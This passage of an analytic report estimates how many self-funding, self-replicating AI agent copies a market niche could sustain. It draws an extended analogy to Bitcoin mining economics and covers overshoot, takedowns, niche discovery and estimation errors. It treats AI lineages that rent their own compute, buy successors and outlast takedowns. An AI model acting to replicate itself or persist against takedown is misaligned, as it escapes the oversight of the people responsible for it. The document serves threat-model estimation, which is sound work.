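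Prat and Walter (2021), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, used this logic to predict total computing power from the price of Bitcoin. The working-paper version, Prat and Walter (2018), explains the mechanism in detail. Mining machines have no other use, so buyers cannot recover their money if the price falls. Miners therefore buy only when revenue per unit of computing power is high enough to cover both the machine and its electricity. Their purchases add computing power, which lowers revenue per unit and keeps it from staying above that level. When revenue falls below it, miners stop buying but keep running their existing machines as long as these earn more than the electricity costs. The revenue needed to justify a purchase falls over time because machines improve.

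The model needs two fitted numbers, the entry level and the rate at which machines improve. Prat and Walter fitted them to 913 days between October 2014 and March 2017, started the simulation at the true computing power on the first day, and gave it only the miners' rewards in dollars after that. Simulated computing power closely followed actual computing power over the whole period, including when they fitted the two numbers to an early part of the period and forecast the rest. The fit was worse around July 2016, when the reward halved, because the model's miners do not anticipate halvings. The model also cannot reproduce a fall in computing power, since it assumes that miners never switch a machine off.

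#### The halving and the price falls

The halving of April 2024 cut the reward from 6.25 bitcoins to 3.125, but computing power still grew over the next year and a half. According to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality*, the difficulty set a record of almost 156 trillion on 29 October 2025. Better machines and a Bitcoin price that had reached about $125,000 that month had presumably outweighed the smaller reward. Saifedean Ammous, an author quoted in the article, estimates that the price has to rise by almost 19 per cent a year to make up for a halving every four years.

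The Block's *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says* reports that the bitcoin price had fallen by 31 per cent by late December 2025, while computing power stayed near its record and many miners slipped to break-even or below. Miners switched machines off later, and by the end of July 2026, with the price at half its peak, computing power had fallen by about 12 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). The article also reports that revenue per block had fallen by 74 per cent since October 2025, but it uses the reward from before the halving for the earlier date. With the correct reward, the fall is 47 per cent.

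The table shows what happened next, with computing power in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. The last column is the value of 450 bitcoins a day at the price shown, divided by computing power, so it leaves out fees.

| Date in 2026 | Price of a bitcoin | Computing power | Revenue per day for a thousandth of an exahash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | $63,100 | 868 | $32.70 |
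| 2 November | $78,000 | 1,069 | $32.80 |
| 21–25 November | $58,100 | 1,035 | $25.30 |

Between July and early November, Bitcoin's price rose by 24 per cent and computing power by 23 per cent, so revenue per unit of computing power ended about where it started. Free entry predicts this, but the close match is partly luck. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) reports that the 30-day average of computing power has risen only about 13 per cent since July, and revenue per unit was about $40 on 1 October before it fell again.

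In November Bitcoin's price dropped by a quarter. 21Shares' *Bitcoin sell-off* (2026) attributes most of the drop to investors withdrawing money and to forced sales by traders who had borrowed, after a hack of the exchange Binance. Because the cause lay outside mining, the drop is a fair test of how a smaller payout affects mining. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that the network cut its mining difficulty by 9.13 per cent on 14 November because miners had switched off machines. By 24 November the network's computing power was 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since China banned mining in 2021.

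According to *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede*, a Turkish news report, the network's computing power had also recovered by 7.8 per cent in the previous week, although the price had not. A lower difficulty gives each remaining machine about a tenth more bitcoins, which may have brought some machines back. Part of the change is also noise. Nobody can count the machines, so analysts infer computing power from the number of blocks found, and chance alone makes a week's total of about 1,008 blocks vary by some 3 per cent.

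The miners with the highest costs left first. ChinaTechNews reports that Antminer S19-generation machines lose money unless electricity costs less than about five cents per kilowatt hour, while the newer S21 still makes a profit. In the terms used for competing agents, the older machines have a higher R*.

The adjustment was slow, however. From October 2025 to July 2026, the payout halved but computing power fell by only an eighth, so most of the loss fell on the machines still running. Copies that rent by the month should adjust faster than miners who own their machines. But a few months after a fall in demand, there would still be many more copies than the rule of thumb predicts.

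### Where the likeness to agents stops

Bitcoin automatically pays whoever makes a correct guess, so miners never have to find clients, write proposals or get rejected work accepted. The payout in bitcoins is also the same whatever miners do, whereas buyers of translations may order more when the price falls and leave when the quality drops.

People decide whether to mine bitcoin. They may keep mining at a loss because they expect the price to recover, and they can spend money that the machines did not earn. ChinaTechNews reports that Riot Platforms, a large mining company, sold 3,778 bitcoins in the first quarter of 2026 and mined 1,473. A lineage of copies can also draw on reserves, as the runs of self-funding servers showed, but it must first earn them or receive them from a sponsor.

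Miners can also use their electricity for other things. Core Scientific plans to stop mining by the end of 2026 and rent its sites to AI companies, and CryptoPotato reports that its revenue from such rentals reached $215.4 million in the third quarter, up from $15 million a year earlier. Some of the recent fall in computing power therefore comes from miners who could have covered their costs but found a better use for their electricity. For copies, the same competition would raise the price of compute.

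Miners don't routinely face anything like a takedown, and the closest event is China's ban, which forced about half of the world's mining power offline within weeks, according to ChinaTechNews. The payout did not change, so the remaining miners earned more per machine. Many of the displaced machines moved to other countries, and total mining power later reached new records. This agrees with the calculation for a single mass takedown, but the comparison is imperfect because miners had time to ship their machines abroad, while a copy loses its lease when its account closes.

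### Overshoot and cycles

A population can grow past its limit and then crash if copies arrive after the work that paid for them is no longer available. Slow payments and prepaid leases make this possible.

Suppose the 475 copies in the example find a job translating an archive of 50,000 documents at $16 each. Working at full speed, they finish in ten or eleven days and earn $800,000, about $640,000 more than they would have made from ordinary tasks. The marketplace holds each payment for 14 days, so the money starts to arrive after the work is done. If the lineage spends the extra money on successors at $800 each, it buys 800, and the population passes 1,200 in a niche that supports 475.

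Each copy then earns about $13 a day, little more than half its rent. Nothing happens at first, because the new copies have 30 days of compute paid for. When those leases run out, the niche covers the rent of only about 650 copies. Several hundred copies lapse over about ten days, and the rest dwindle toward 475 as takedowns remove copies that the lineage can't afford to replace. For the population to fall well below 475, something else would have to go wrong, such as hurried work driving buyers away.

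A lineage that checked the number of open tasks before buying copies would avoid this overshoot. Delays also do little harm in a niche with a steady flow of tasks. The niche in the example never pays more than $16,000 a day, so a lineage with no savings or credit can't support a population far above the limit for long. Overshoot requires a windfall, a sudden fall in demand, or a supplier who lets customers run up a bill.

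Copies bought together also tend to disappear together. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's run without income, 16 of the 33 servers lasted between 88 and 92 days. An observer who saw so many expire within a few weeks might conclude that someone had started taking servers down.

The numbers of agents can also swing without any windfall or delay if several types of agent compete for several resources. In 1999, the ecologists Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed in simulations of plankton that competition for three or more essential resources can produce cycles that never settle, some with no regular pattern. One species overtakes another, then runs short of a resource that a third uses better. More species than resources can survive this way, which the steady-state theory rules out. Nobody has looked for such cycles among AI agents. But if agents needed paid work, scarce servers and usable accounts,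 a type that was vanishing one month could be common the next, and an estimate would have to give a range instead of a single number.

### Agents that find new niches

The most serious objection to any figure like 475 is that it assumes the niche is fixed. A capable agent in a full translation market might start selling something else or create a new service. The limit would then change as fast as agents could find new work, and no calculation based on today's niches would give an upper bound on the population.

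Bitcoin's payout limits the computing power that mining can support, but it did not stop the mining company Core Scientific from turning its sites into data centres. Humans made that change, using assets that AI companies already wanted, whereas the small agents described earlier had to attract their own customers and earned about a dollar in total.

The objection is correct about the total, but the model still applies inside each niche. A new niche supports copies only if the first one there can earn more than w*, and it fills until income per copy falls to w*. A niche with a small flow of work supports few copies, no matter how cleverly it was discovered. A new service adds to the total only if its buyers spend money they would not have spent in an old niche.

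The question is then whether agents find niches faster than niches close. A niche can close because clients start doing the work themselves, because authorised agents fill it, or because a platform shuts it. Let z be the share of niches that close each day, n the number of copies that a typical niche supports, and s the chance per day that a copy finds another niche of the same size. Each niche then yields sn new ones a day, and the number of niches grows only if

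sn > z

This is the break-even condition again, with niches in place of copies. The ecologist Richard Levins used a similar balance in 1969 for species that live in scattered patches of habitat. If niches last 200 days on average, z is 0.5 per cent a day. A niche of 475 copies has to lead to one new niche in that time, so each copy needs about a 1 in 95,000 chance per day of finding one. Although this chance is small, the 475 copies at the limit have no money to spare for searching.

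Suppose instead that each copy spends $4 a day looking for new work. Break-even income rises to $36, and the niche supports 419 copies, which together spend about $335,000 searching over 200 days. The number of niches holds steady if finding one costs $335,000 and grows if it costs less. An analyst could try to estimate the cost of finding a niche by recording how often agents find work that nobody gave them, how much they spend searching, and how much the work pays.

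Copies that skip the search have lower costs and would eventually displace the searchers from a shared niche, as the R* rule predicts. But their advantage is only half a per cent a day, so a few of them would need more than two years to become as common as the searchers, and the niche would usually have closed by then. Selection could therefore favour searchers if niches are short-lived and copies that skip the search if niches last.

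If sn is greater than z, the number of niches grows until agents have found most of those that exist, or until their demand for compute pushes up its price. An estimate for one niche is then a lower bound, and the analyst should also report how fast the number of niches is growing. If sn is less than z, the population falls as niches close, even if every open niche is full.

### Common errors

**Mistaking early growth for persistence.** The first copies in the example multiply at 12.6 per cent a day. At that rate, one copy would become almost 300,000 in 100 days, but the niche supports only 475. A population can also grow by spending savings while income per copy is below break-even. Estimates with this error give a growth rate without income per copy, or rely on a record too short for savings to have run out. Falling income per copy during growth suggests that crowding has begun.

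An estimate mistakes benchmark pay for income when it multiplies a success rate by a price without stating how many jobs a copy wins and what it costs to win them. At Fable 5.2's success rate on the Remote Labor Index and $600 a project, an attempt is worth $248, but a copy that won jobs only as often as the average freelancer in Siddiq and Zhang's data would earn about $6 a day.

**Mistaking one niche for the economy.** An analyst may take the pay from one lucrative kind of work and assume that any number of copies can earn it. The estimate then leaves out the rate at which tasks arrive, so doubling the number of copies doubles their estimated total income. The opposite mistake is to present one niche's limit of 475 agents as the limit for all agents.

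An estimate can go wrong by treating the average copy as the best one, as in this example from bitcoin mining. *Bitcoin Kurs* cites an estimate that miners spent an average of $75,500 in cash per bitcoin in the second quarter of 2026. The price was $58,100, but computing power was only 8 per cent lower than a year before, rather than collapsing as the average cost would suggest. The Turkish report puts the cost with modern machines at about $55,000, so their owners had no reason to stop.

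An average can mislead in the same way about copies. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 copies earn $24 a day and 100 earn $64. The average is $28, which is below break-even, but the population can still grow if the difference is inherited and pay holds up. The 100 then grow by 4 per cent a day while the rest shrink by 1 per cent, so the total falls to about 956 after 16 days and rises to about 1,600 by day 60. If the high earners were only lucky that week, their descendants would earn no more than the others, and the population would shrink as the average implies. A mean alone can't distinguish the two cases, but separate income records for each lineage over several months could.
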